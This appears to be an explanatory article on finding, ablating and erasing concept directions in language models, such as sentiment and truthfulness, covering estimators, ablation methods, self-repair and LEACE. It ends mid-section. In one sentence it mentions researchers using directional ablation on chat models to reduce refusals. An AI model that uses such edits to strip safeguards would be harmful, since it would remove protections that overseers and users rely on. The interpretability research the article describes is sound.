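# Removing and transferring concept directions in language models to suppress properties of text

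## What is a concept direction, and what does it mean to remove one?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It represents each small piece of text as a long list of numbers, and each stage of the computation changes the list a little. Many properties of text, such as whether a film review is favourable, which language a sentence is in or whether a statement is true, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of those lists, called a concept direction. Researchers estimate concept directions from examples, remove them while the model runs so that the property fades from its output, and sometimes transfer them from one model to another. They do this to learn how a model works, or to correct a bias or change a chatbot's manner without retraining the model.

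### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a sentence, a simpler program splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a starting vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, twelve in the early model GPT-2 small and several dozen in larger models. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information about the film that "it" refers to. The MLP processes each token separately, using thousands of small units called neurons.

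Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running sum of these updates is called the residual stream, and a token's hidden state is the vector the model holds for that token after a given layer. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Later layers work only from the hidden states, so editing one can affect everything the model computes from it.

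A hidden state in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, or a point in 768-dimensional space. The geometry is the same in two dimensions, where a hidden state might be $h = (2, 1)$ and a direction of length one might be $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. This number measures how far $h$ extends along $d$. The projection of $h$ onto $d$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $d$, here $2d = (1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting it from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose dot product with $d$ is zero. Directional ablation is essentially this subtraction. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by both their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

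### Sentiment as an example

Sentiment, the favourable or unfavourable tone of a text, is a convenient property to study because it is common and easy to judge. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for it in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which are small by present standards. They fitted a direction to 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives. Projections onto such directions were easy to interpret on quite different text, including the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

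The projection also changes with context. In the sentence "You never fail", the hidden state for "fail" starts on the negative side of the direction and crosses to the positive side after a few layers. Of 27 such negations tested, between 78% and 100% flipped, depending on the method used to estimate the direction.

Two further experiments changed the model's computation. The first used steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs. The researchers gave the model the start of an enthusiastic film review and steered it towards negative sentiment. Larger multiples made the continuations more negative, and the text stayed coherent. In the second experiment, they ablated the direction while a model classified real film reviews, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating the direction only at commas caused a 36% loss, because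 the model had stored the tone of the preceding clause there for later use. Removing sentiment only at the emotional words would therefore have missed much of it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent properties of their input, such as sentiment, as directions. The phrase spread quickly after a 2022 paper on small "toy" networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers using it in 2025.

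The strongest form of the hypothesis, that all properties are directions, is false. Language models lay out the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak form, that some properties are directions, has a great deal of support but is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one property and one dataset. The result can also depend on how the researcher defines the property. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes (classifiers that read a property from the hidden state by taking a weighted sum of its numbers) were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones. Accuracy reached 99% when the same information was described as the current player's discs versus the opponent's.

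Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the hypothesis a precise form by splitting it in two. The first half concerns how the model stores properties. It treats the hidden state as a sum,

$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m,$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly the text has property $i$ and $a_i$ is the vector in which the model records it. The second half concerns reading: for each property there is a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with $h$ comes out close to $z_i$.

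A model presumably needs to represent far more properties than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more at *nearly* right angles. The proposal that networks use these extra directions is known as superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, the properties interfere with one another. When a probe measures sentiment, every other property present in the text adds a small error, in proportion to the overlap between that property's vector and the sentiment probe. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in which five concepts are packed into two neurons, and activating "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple".

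Superposition works as long as few properties are present at once. If a text involves at most $k$ properties, and any two directions overlap by less than $\epsilon / k$, the errors add up to less than $\epsilon$. Garg and colleagues use this to show that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store $m$ properties and read all of them linearly. Because the required dimensions grow only with the logarithm of $m$, the number of properties can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A nonlinear decoder needs only about $k \log (m/k)$ dimensions, so a hidden state may in principle hold more than linear probes can read from it.

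If directions overlap, subtracting one also takes a little away from others. "The direction" of a property is also ambiguous, because the vector that stores it, $a_i$, need not point the same way as the vector that reads it best, $b_i$. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the stored vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but two suitably tilted probes still separate them perfectly. Anyone removing a property's direction therefore has to choose between $a_i$ and $b_i$.

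A newer question is why training produces directions at all. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved the training process exactly for a minimal network that learns two concepts, shape and colour, and tracked whether the direction from circle to square was the same for red objects as for blue ones. How closely the two directions agree at the end of training depends on the structure of both the inputs and the targets, and the agreement improves with depth. It need not become perfect. In an image network they trained, it levelled off well short of perfect agreement, which suggests that a direction estimated in one kind of text may only partly fit another.

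In autumn 2026 researchers disputed the common view that superposition leaves MLP neurons hopelessly mixed. In October Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. He estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The next month Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The outcome may not matter for concept directions,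 because the residual stream could be in superposition even if the neurons are not, as Linsefors (2026) expects in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*.

### From word embeddings to chat models

Researchers first removed directions from word embeddings, tables that give each word a single vector whatever its context. In these embeddings, the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that the same arithmetic produces the analogy in their title. They found a gender direction in a 300-dimensional embedding and set the projection onto it to zero for words that are not gendered by definition. This removed the gender component from "nurse" but not from "queen". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that gender information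 remained after the removal. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 of the words that had leaned most strongly male or female predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, compared with 98% before the removal. Between 2020 and 2023 researchers developed methods of concept erasure, which change vectors so that a whole class of classifiers, usually the linear ones, can no longer detect the property. In 2023 several groups began steering language models as they ran, and by 2024 others were applying directional ablation to chat models, including to reduce their tendency to refuse requests.

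### Three aims of removal

Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction completely, but Gonen and Goldberg could still recover gender. Whether the removal failed depends on its purpose, and people who speak of "removing" a property may have any of three aims.

One goal of removing a concept direction is to stop the model from expressing a property. For example, a newspaper may want summaries of film reviews that leave out the reviewers' enthusiasm or scorn, and it can check for neutrality by having people rate the summaries. This goal can be met even if the model still represents a review as scathing and correctly says so when asked.

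A different aim is to stop the model from using the property. Suppose a school has a model grade essays and does not want cheerful essays to score higher. The test is to change an essay's tone, keep everything else fixed and see whether the grade changes. A probe cannot show whether the model uses the property because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a property can be readable in the hidden state without the later layers doing anything with it. Only an intervention can show whether they use it. In the ablation experiment of Tigges and colleagues, the model's classifications got much worse once the direction was removed, which is evidence that the model was using it. Stopping a model from using a property does not stop it from expressing that property, so a grader that ignores an essay's tone may still write cheerful comments.

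The most demanding aim is to make the property impossible to recover from the hidden states. For example, a company might want to share hidden states without letting outsiders recover its customers' sentiment. The natural check is to train new probes on the edited hidden states, but a probe's failure is evidence only about classifiers of the same type. In the word embeddings, every neutral word had a projection of zero onto the gender direction, so measuring along that direction could not detect gender, but the nonlinear classifier used the rest of the vector.

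The aims are only loosely connected. If no method could recover sentiment from all the hidden states at some layer taken together, the later layers could not use it either, because they have no other source. Preventing linear probes from recovering it guarantees much less, since the later layers are not linear. Removing a property from the output guarantees very little about the hidden states, because the model can keep the property in full without expressing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found signs of this in models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

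## How is the direction for a property found?

To find a concept direction, researchers collect two groups of texts that differ in one property, record the model's hidden states on them, and compute a vector that separates the two groups. Some of the choices made at each step affect the result more than the formula used to compute the vector does.

### From texts to hidden states

Ideally, the texts differ only in the property. Tigges and colleagues came close to this by filling a template for short film reviews ("I thought this movie was ...") with words such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or "horrible" and "hated". The rest of the text stays the same, so differences between the hidden states mostly reflect sentiment.

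The choice of texts to compare also determines which property the direction represents. Tigges and colleagues found a direction for emotionally charged words in general as well as one for sentiment. Comparing favourable reviews with unfavourable ones cancels the emotional charge they share, while comparing favourable reviews with neutral ones would mix charge with sentiment.

When the property is a way of answering, researchers often add an instruction to half of the prompts. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it". Half of the prompts began with an instruction, for example to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage.

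Next, researchers run the model on every text and record the hidden state at one layer and one token. In the film template, the obvious token is the adjective. In longer texts, many researchers use the last token, but Davarmanesh and colleagues found that a shift of two tokens can determine whether a direction works at all. Every prompt to their Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters ends with the same four tokens, which open the model's turn. Using the first of these, they could steer the model towards about 75% of the fears they tested, compared with about 10% using the third. For moods, the third token worked better, with a success rate of 99% compared with 73% for the first.

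They solved this by picking, at each layer, the token that attends most to the instruction. Across 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas and academic specialities, this raised the share they could steer towards from 49% to 78%. They then replaced the yes-or-no labels with graded ones. An instruction to act afraid of snakes should change an answer about one's greatest fear much more than an answer about the colour of the sky, so they labelled each prompt by how strongly the chosen token attended to the instruction. The full framework succeeded for about 95% of the concepts. These figures come from a more elaborate learning algorithm than the ones described below, but choosing the token this way brought similar improvements with the simpler methods. When steering fails, the reason may therefore be only that the researcher read the hidden state at the wrong token.

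### Five estimators

Tigges and colleagues compared five ways of turning hidden states into a direction. The simplest is the mean difference,

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0,$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average hidden state of the texts with the property and $\mu_0$ is the average of the texts without it. If the averages are $(2, 3)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the mean difference is $(3, 4)$. Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector $(0.6, 0.8)$.

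The average difference in activations can be calculated even if the differences for individual pairs of texts point in quite different directions. To detect this, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calculates the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference. A low average similarity means that no single direction describes the pairs well.

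A logistic-regression probe starts from the task of classification. It gives each text a probability of being favourable,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}},$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The direction is $w$ divided by its length.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does not use the labels. It pools all the hidden states and finds the direction along which they vary most, which will be sentiment only if sentiment is the largest difference among the texts. PCA also does not determine which way along that line the property increases, so *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, reverses the vector if texts with the property have the lower average projection. K-means, which also works without labels, sorts the hidden states into two clusters, and the direction is the line from one cluster's centre to the other's.

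The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses the model's output to find the direction. It takes a favourable and an unfavourable sentence and swaps their projections onto a candidate direction, leaving the rest of each hidden state unchanged. The model then continues from the altered states. Training adjusts the direction until the swap changes the model's next word as much as possible, for instance from "great" to "terrible".

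For the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the five directions were as follows.

| | Mean difference | Logistic regression | PCA | K-means | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| PCA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| K-means | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.73 |
| DAS | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1 |

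A random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.02 with any of the five directions. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy approximations of one underlying direction. But a cosine similarity of 0.73 corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees, and the directions differed in accuracy. When the researchers used them to pick out positive and negative words in web text, logistic regression was the most accurate at 89%, while DAS reached 86% and the mean difference 80%.

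The methods ranked differently when Tigges and colleagues used the directions to alter predictions. In the larger model Pythia-1.4b, they swapped sentiment between pairs of phrases from real film reviews. The DAS direction reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases, against 17.4% for the mean difference and 16.8% for logistic regression. DAS has an advantage here because it is trained for exactly this kind of swap, and they warn that it may overfit or push hidden states to unnatural values. But they had trained it only on the template, so what it learned carried over to real reviews.

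Film sentiment is an easy case, and the template makes it easier. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic regression with the mean difference for honesty and compassion in two much larger models, with 70 and 27 billion parameters. The two methods' estimates were again close, at every layer and for both traits.

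### Directions without paired texts

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each of these vectors is a candidate direction, and the researcher looks for one that is active on texts with the property. The researcher doesn't have to name the property in advance, but the dictionary may not contain a vector that matches it closely.

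Researchers disagree about whether such entries are good for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, reported that even simple baselines outperformed them. But *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that the entries can outperform those baselines, based on tests on a Gemma 2 model with data from Stack Exchange forums.

A researcher can instead optimise a vector on a single example. The procedure starts with an arbitrary vector and adjusts it until adding it to the hidden state makes the model likely to give a chosen reply to one prompt. This helps when the behaviour is too rare to supply many examples. However, the quality of the vector depends heavily on the example. Vectors from different examples can have similar effects while pointing in very different directions, so an effective vector is not necessarily *the* direction of the property.

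### Why the best detector need not be the best lever

People use directions both to detect properties and to change them. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that stores a property from the vector that best reads it. They prove that the two can be almost at right angles, but must nearly coincide if both have lengths close to 1. In theory, then, the direction that detects a property could differ greatly from the one that changes it, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens in real models.

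Such a gap can arise because hidden states vary for many reasons. Some favourable reviews are long and others short, some are formal and others chatty, so their hidden states scatter around the average. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes this scatter. It records how much each coordinate varies among texts of the same class and how strongly the coordinates vary together. The mean difference ignores $\Sigma$. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical statistical method, corrects for it:

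$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Of all directions, this one gives the widest gap between the class averages relative to the scatter within the classes.

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates and $\Delta\mu = (2, 0)$. Within each class both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = (5.56, -4.44).$$

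Scaled to length one, the discriminant is $(0.78, -0.62)$, which is 39 degrees away from the mean difference.

The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it cannot be used alone to separate them. But it rises and falls with the scatter in the first coordinate, so subtracting some of it cancels much of that scatter. The class averages are 2 standard deviations apart along the mean difference and 3.3 apart along the discriminant. A standard measure for probes is the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. If the scatter is normally distributed, the AUROC in this example rises from 0.92 to 0.99.

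The correction helps classification by removing noise that the two coordinates share, but it makes the discriminant worse for steering. Moving along the discriminant far enough to raise the first coordinate by 2 also lowers the second by 1.6. The two classes do not differ in the second coordinate, so lowering it does not help change the property. Because the coordinates normally rise and fall together, it also moves the hidden state into a region where few real texts lie. The mean difference raises the first coordinate by the same amount and leaves the second unchanged.

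Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, pointed out that logistic regression can miss the truth direction when true and false statements also vary in another feature whose direction is not at right angles to it. Probes based on the mean difference classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and their directions had more influence on the model's output.

### Probing and steering along one family of directions

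A comparison of two directions leaves open whether something between them would be better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore tested a whole family,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. When $\lambda$ is small, the correction for scatter is strong. As $\lambda$ grows, the correction fades and $w_\lambda$ approaches the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example the angle between them is 39 degrees for $\lambda$ near 0, 22 degrees for $\lambda = 1$ and 4 degrees for $\lambda = 10$. The added term also solves a practical problem. A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, and with fewer texts than coordinates $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

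The scale of hidden states varies widely between models, so Sadeghi and Becker measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. They studied three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that tend to elicit false answers from people, for truthfulness, and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They tested 13 values of $\lambda$, from $0.001\tau$ to $1000\tau$, as well as the mean difference itself.

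Steering harder nearly always produces a larger effect, so to make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker tested all directions at the same small side effect. They measured the side effect as the change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the shift in the model's preference for the true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the shift towards words like "great" and away from words like "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

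In all six combinations of model and property, different directions in the family worked best for probing and steering. Probing was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, and fell to 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest for $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at $\tau$ had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect, and no direction in the family clearly beat the mean difference.

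Geometry explains most of this. At the probe end, the direction's cosine with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46, so most of the push went in other directions. The researchers could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard without exceeding the permitted side effect, which was too little to compensate. A prediction that counts only the part of the push along the mean difference correctly located the best steering region in all six cases.

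Sentiment seemed to be an exception in the first experiment, where the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better. But the probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment using the steering prompt as the probe's text too. For truthfulness, they matched the texts by removing an instruction from the steering prompt. The table gives the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ as a share of the mean difference's effect.

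| Property | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, steering along the probe direction became weak for sentiment too. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The odd value of 1.30 for Gemma arose mainly because the mean difference lost about two thirds of its effect once the instruction was removed. Probing and steering still worked best in different regions in all six combinations. The separation is therefore robust, but the exact location of the best steering direction depends on details such as the prompt.

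The same pattern appeared in a sweep over ten depths in each model. The steering optimum was closer to the mean difference than the probing optimum was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, although the two regions overlapped in four of those. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama. The sweep also showed that probe performance is a poor guide to which layer to steer. For truthfulness in Llama, the best AUROC fell only from 0.946 at layer 10 to 0.937 at layer 28, while the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.455 to 0.011.

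The separation may be wider for some properties than for others. Sadeghi and Becker also studied a direction for "unknown", which distinguishes questions the model can answer correctly from those it cannot. Steering along it makes the model say "I don't know" more often. The probe direction produced 73–100% as many additional abstentions on uncertain errors as the mean difference did. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) steers a model's reasoning with the discriminant $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ instead of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker added directions to hidden states or rotated the states towards them, but did not ablate anything, so their results are only indirect evidence about which direction to remove.

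### When a direction absorbs a correlated property

In the two-dimensional example, the probe used the second coordinate because that made it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use other features even when they don't improve its accuracy.

Their argument concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example. Logistic regression tends towards such a classifier when a line can separate the classes perfectly and training continues long enough without a penalty on large weights. For example, suppose the hidden states of four reviews record sentiment in the first coordinate and formality in the second. The favourable reviews are at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and the unfavourable ones are at $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. A probe that uses sentiment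 alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe along $(0.71, 0.71)$, which weights formality as heavily as sentiment, does too, but with a margin of 1.41, so training will tend towards this second probe.

This happens because formality correlates with sentiment in the two reviews nearest the dividing line. Across all the reviews, favourable and unfavourable ones are equally formal on average, so the mean difference is $(4, 0)$, which is pure sentiment.

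Ablating the probe's direction here would work poorly. It would turn $(3, -1)$ into $(2, -2)$ and $(-3, 1)$ into $(-2, 2)$, so these two reviews would keep most of their sentiment and become more extreme in formality. Kumar and colleagues found similar damage in real data with a method that repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. They applied it to classifiers they had built not to use the unwanted property, so correct removal should have left them unaffected. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property to remove was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data, repeated removal eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Two classifiers of tweets fell below 60% accuracy. Removing a single direction does less harm than the many successive removals that produced these results.

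The proof assumes that the property and the correlated feature occupy separate coordinates, and that the probe reaches the maximum margin. In practice, researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, which keeps the probe from reaching that margin. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a logistic-regression probe for truth and found that which features had the largest weights depended strongly on the amount of regularisation. A claim about which features a probe relies on may therefore reflect the researcher's settings as much as the model.

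The mean difference has no such setting, but it also picks up correlated properties if the two sets of texts differ in them on average. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts, they compared a set of texts with a natural mix of topics to one in which they deliberately drew about 90% from a single group of topics. With the skewed texts, a direction based on averages had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, so it mostly represented the topic. Its steering score, which combines expression of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306.

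Subtracting the known topic direction raised the score back to 0.583, but usually nobody has labelled the confound. Xenos and colleagues propose a correction that needs only texts for several other concepts. It finds the directions along which hidden states vary strongly for the target concept and weakly for the others, and keeps only the part of the mean-based direction that lies in their span. With the skewed texts, the correction scored 0.543 and reduced the cosine with the topic direction to 0.07. It can filter out only variation that also appears in the other concepts' texts. It would still treat a quirk found only in the target's texts, such as a phrase in every favourable review, as part of the concept.

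## How is a direction removed, and what does each method guarantee?

Once researchers have found a direction, they can shift every hidden state along it, set the component along it to zero or to its average, or change the model's weights so that no layer adds to that component. Some of these edits leave a linear probe as accurate as before. Even after the best linear edit, a nonlinear classifier may still detect the property easily.

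### Four ways to edit the component

The simplest edit is steering with a minus sign. It subtracts the same multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $v$, here of length one, from every hidden state:

$$h' = h - \alpha v.$$

Subtracting a fixed vector $v$ that points towards favourable sentiment makes favourable and unfavourable reviews look less favourable by the same amount. The gap between them stays the same, so a probe can still separate them if its threshold is adjusted. Fixed subtraction may change what the model writes, but it does not guarantee that a probe can no longer detect sentiment.

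Directional ablation subtracts each hidden state's own component along $v$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

For $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the component of $h$ along $v$ is 2.6, so ablation subtracts $2.6v = (1.56, 2.08)$ and leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$. Another hidden state, $(1, 0)$, has a component of 0.6, so ablation subtracts only $0.6v$. Subtracting a fixed $2.6v$ instead would change its component to $-2$. After ablation, every text has the same component along $v$, zero, but a probe along another direction may still detect the property.

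Zero is not always a neutral value, because hidden states need not centre on the origin. Suppose favourable reviews have an average component of 5 and unfavourable ones an average of 3. Setting the component to zero then moves every review far beyond the typical unfavourable one. Resetting it to the average over all texts avoids this. If $\mu$ is the average hidden state, the edit is

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu) \cdot v\big)\,v.$$

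If the average component is 2, setting the component to its average changes the hidden state $(3, 1)$ to $(2.64, 0.52)$, while setting it to zero gives $(1.44, -1.08)$. The two results differ by the same vector for every text, so the choice doesn't matter to a newly trained linear probe, but it can affect the later layers, which training has adapted to the usual range of values.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put such choices on a common scale. They edited single neurons in four chat models that judged statements true or false, and gave each statement a twin with the opposite answer. A dose of $+1$ leaves the neuron at its own value, $-1$ gives it the twin's value, and 0 puts it halfway between. In the film example, suppose a favourable review has a component of 5 and its twin has 3. Zeroing the component is then a dose of $-4$ for the review and $+4$ for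 the twin, whose unfavourable sentiment it exaggerates. Resetting the component to its average gives a dose near 0 overall, but the doses for an individual pair can be far from 0. If a pair's values are 4.6 and 4.4, a reset to 4 is a dose of $-5$ for one and $+5$ for the other. The strength of the edit therefore depends on the data, and two studies that both "ablate" a component may have changed it in quite different ways.

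The projection can also become part of the model. Each attention or MLP block ends with a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that produces the update to the residual stream. Replacing it with

$$W_{\text{out}}' = (I - vv^{\top})\,W_{\text{out}},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $vv^{\top}$ is the matrix that projects onto $v$, prevents the block from writing along $v$. If every other source of updates, including the token embeddings, gets the same treatment, the hidden state never has a component along $v$. The hidden state is a sum of updates, and projecting a sum gives the same result as adding up the projected terms, so this is equivalent to ablating $v$ after every update. It costs nothing extra when the model runs, but the user can no longer switch the edit off for a particular prompt.

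### Why later layers can undo a removal

Ablating $v$ at a single layer guarantees a zero component along $v$ only at that layer. The next layer computes an update from the edited hidden states, and this update may reintroduce a component along $v$. The model can derive that component from other directions in the same hidden state or from other tokens, such as the commas where GPT-2 stores the tone of a clause.

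*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports ablations in Ouro, a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Ablating a concept's direction only during the second loop changed none of the model's answers, because later loops derived the content again. Removing ten directions during that loop did have an effect.

The model can rebuild more of an erased component when more layers follow the erasure. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) measured this for a component that arises when several models are merged, not for a concept. The remaining layers restored the component to 99–100% of its original size after erasure at depth 3 or 8, to 94% after erasure at depth 14, and to 84% after erasure at depth 20. The early erasures had practically no effect on the output.

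Added vectors fade too. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the component along an injected direction decayed exponentially over the following layers. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), layers make such corrections to one another several times on nearly every token, even without an intervention.

Ahmad and colleagues propose a different explanation for what researchers call self-repair, the tendency of later components to make up for an ablated one. In each of their models, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the true-or-false verdict. They then examined 81 other units that these neurons could influence, most of them later neurons, and measured how much each contributed to the verdict as the dose $\lambda$ changed. For 68 of them the contribution followed a straight line,

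$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

and lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two new ones to within about 9% of each unit's range. In 52 cases the slope $\gamma$ was negative. Such a unit works as a counterweight: it pushes against the main signal in the untouched model, and pushes less when the signal weakens. So nothing has to switch on after an ablation. The signal and part of the opposition to it disappear together, and the output changes less than the signal's importance would suggest. The evidence covers one task and a single token position, and it is unclear how far it extends to free-form text.

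Either way, removing a property from the whole computation requires edits at many layers, which makes it more important that each edit removes enough of the property and damages little else.

### Linear guardedness

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition under which an edit defeats linear probes. Hidden states $h$ linearly guard a property if no predictor of the form $b + w \cdot h$ has a lower average loss, or prediction error, than the best constant guess. If 60% of reviews are favourable, for instance, the best constant guess assigns each review a 60% chance of being favourable. The definition covers all convex (bowl-shaped) losses, including the one that logistic regression minimises.

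The central theorem is that hidden states linearly guard a property if and only if every class has the same mean hidden state. For sentiment, this means that favourable and unfavourable reviews must have the same average hidden state.

Equal class means are enough to prevent any linear predictor from beating a constant guess when the loss is convex. Suppose we replace a linear predictor's prediction for each text with its average prediction for that text's class. By Jensen's inequality, this cannot increase the average loss. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, so when the means are equal, the replacement is a constant guess.

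For the converse, start a logistic-regression probe at $w = 0$ with the best constant guess $p$, the share of favourable reviews. The gradient of the average loss with respect to $w$ is

$$p(1-p)(\mu_0 - \mu_1),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the means of the favourable and unfavourable reviews. If the means differ, the gradient is not zero, and moving $w$ slightly in the direction $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the loss. The probe can then beat the constant guess.

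The theorem does not quite guarantee chance accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose three favourable reviews have the values 1, 1 and −2 along some direction, and three unfavourable ones have −1, −1 and 2. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression gives the direction zero weight, but a threshold at zero still classifies four of the six reviews correctly.

The theorem also implies that the direction to ablate against linear probes is the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, because ablating it makes the class means equal. Ablating the direction of an accurate probe usually leaves part of the mean difference, which a new probe can use.

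### The LEACE formula

Many edits make the class means equal, including the useless one that replaces every hidden state with the same vector. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the hidden states least. It minimises the mean squared distance between original and edited states among all affine edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that achieve linear guardedness. The formula is

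$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu).$$

Here $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, $W^{+}$ reverses $W$, and $P$ is an orthogonal projection. $\Sigma$ is now the covariance matrix of all hidden states pooled together.

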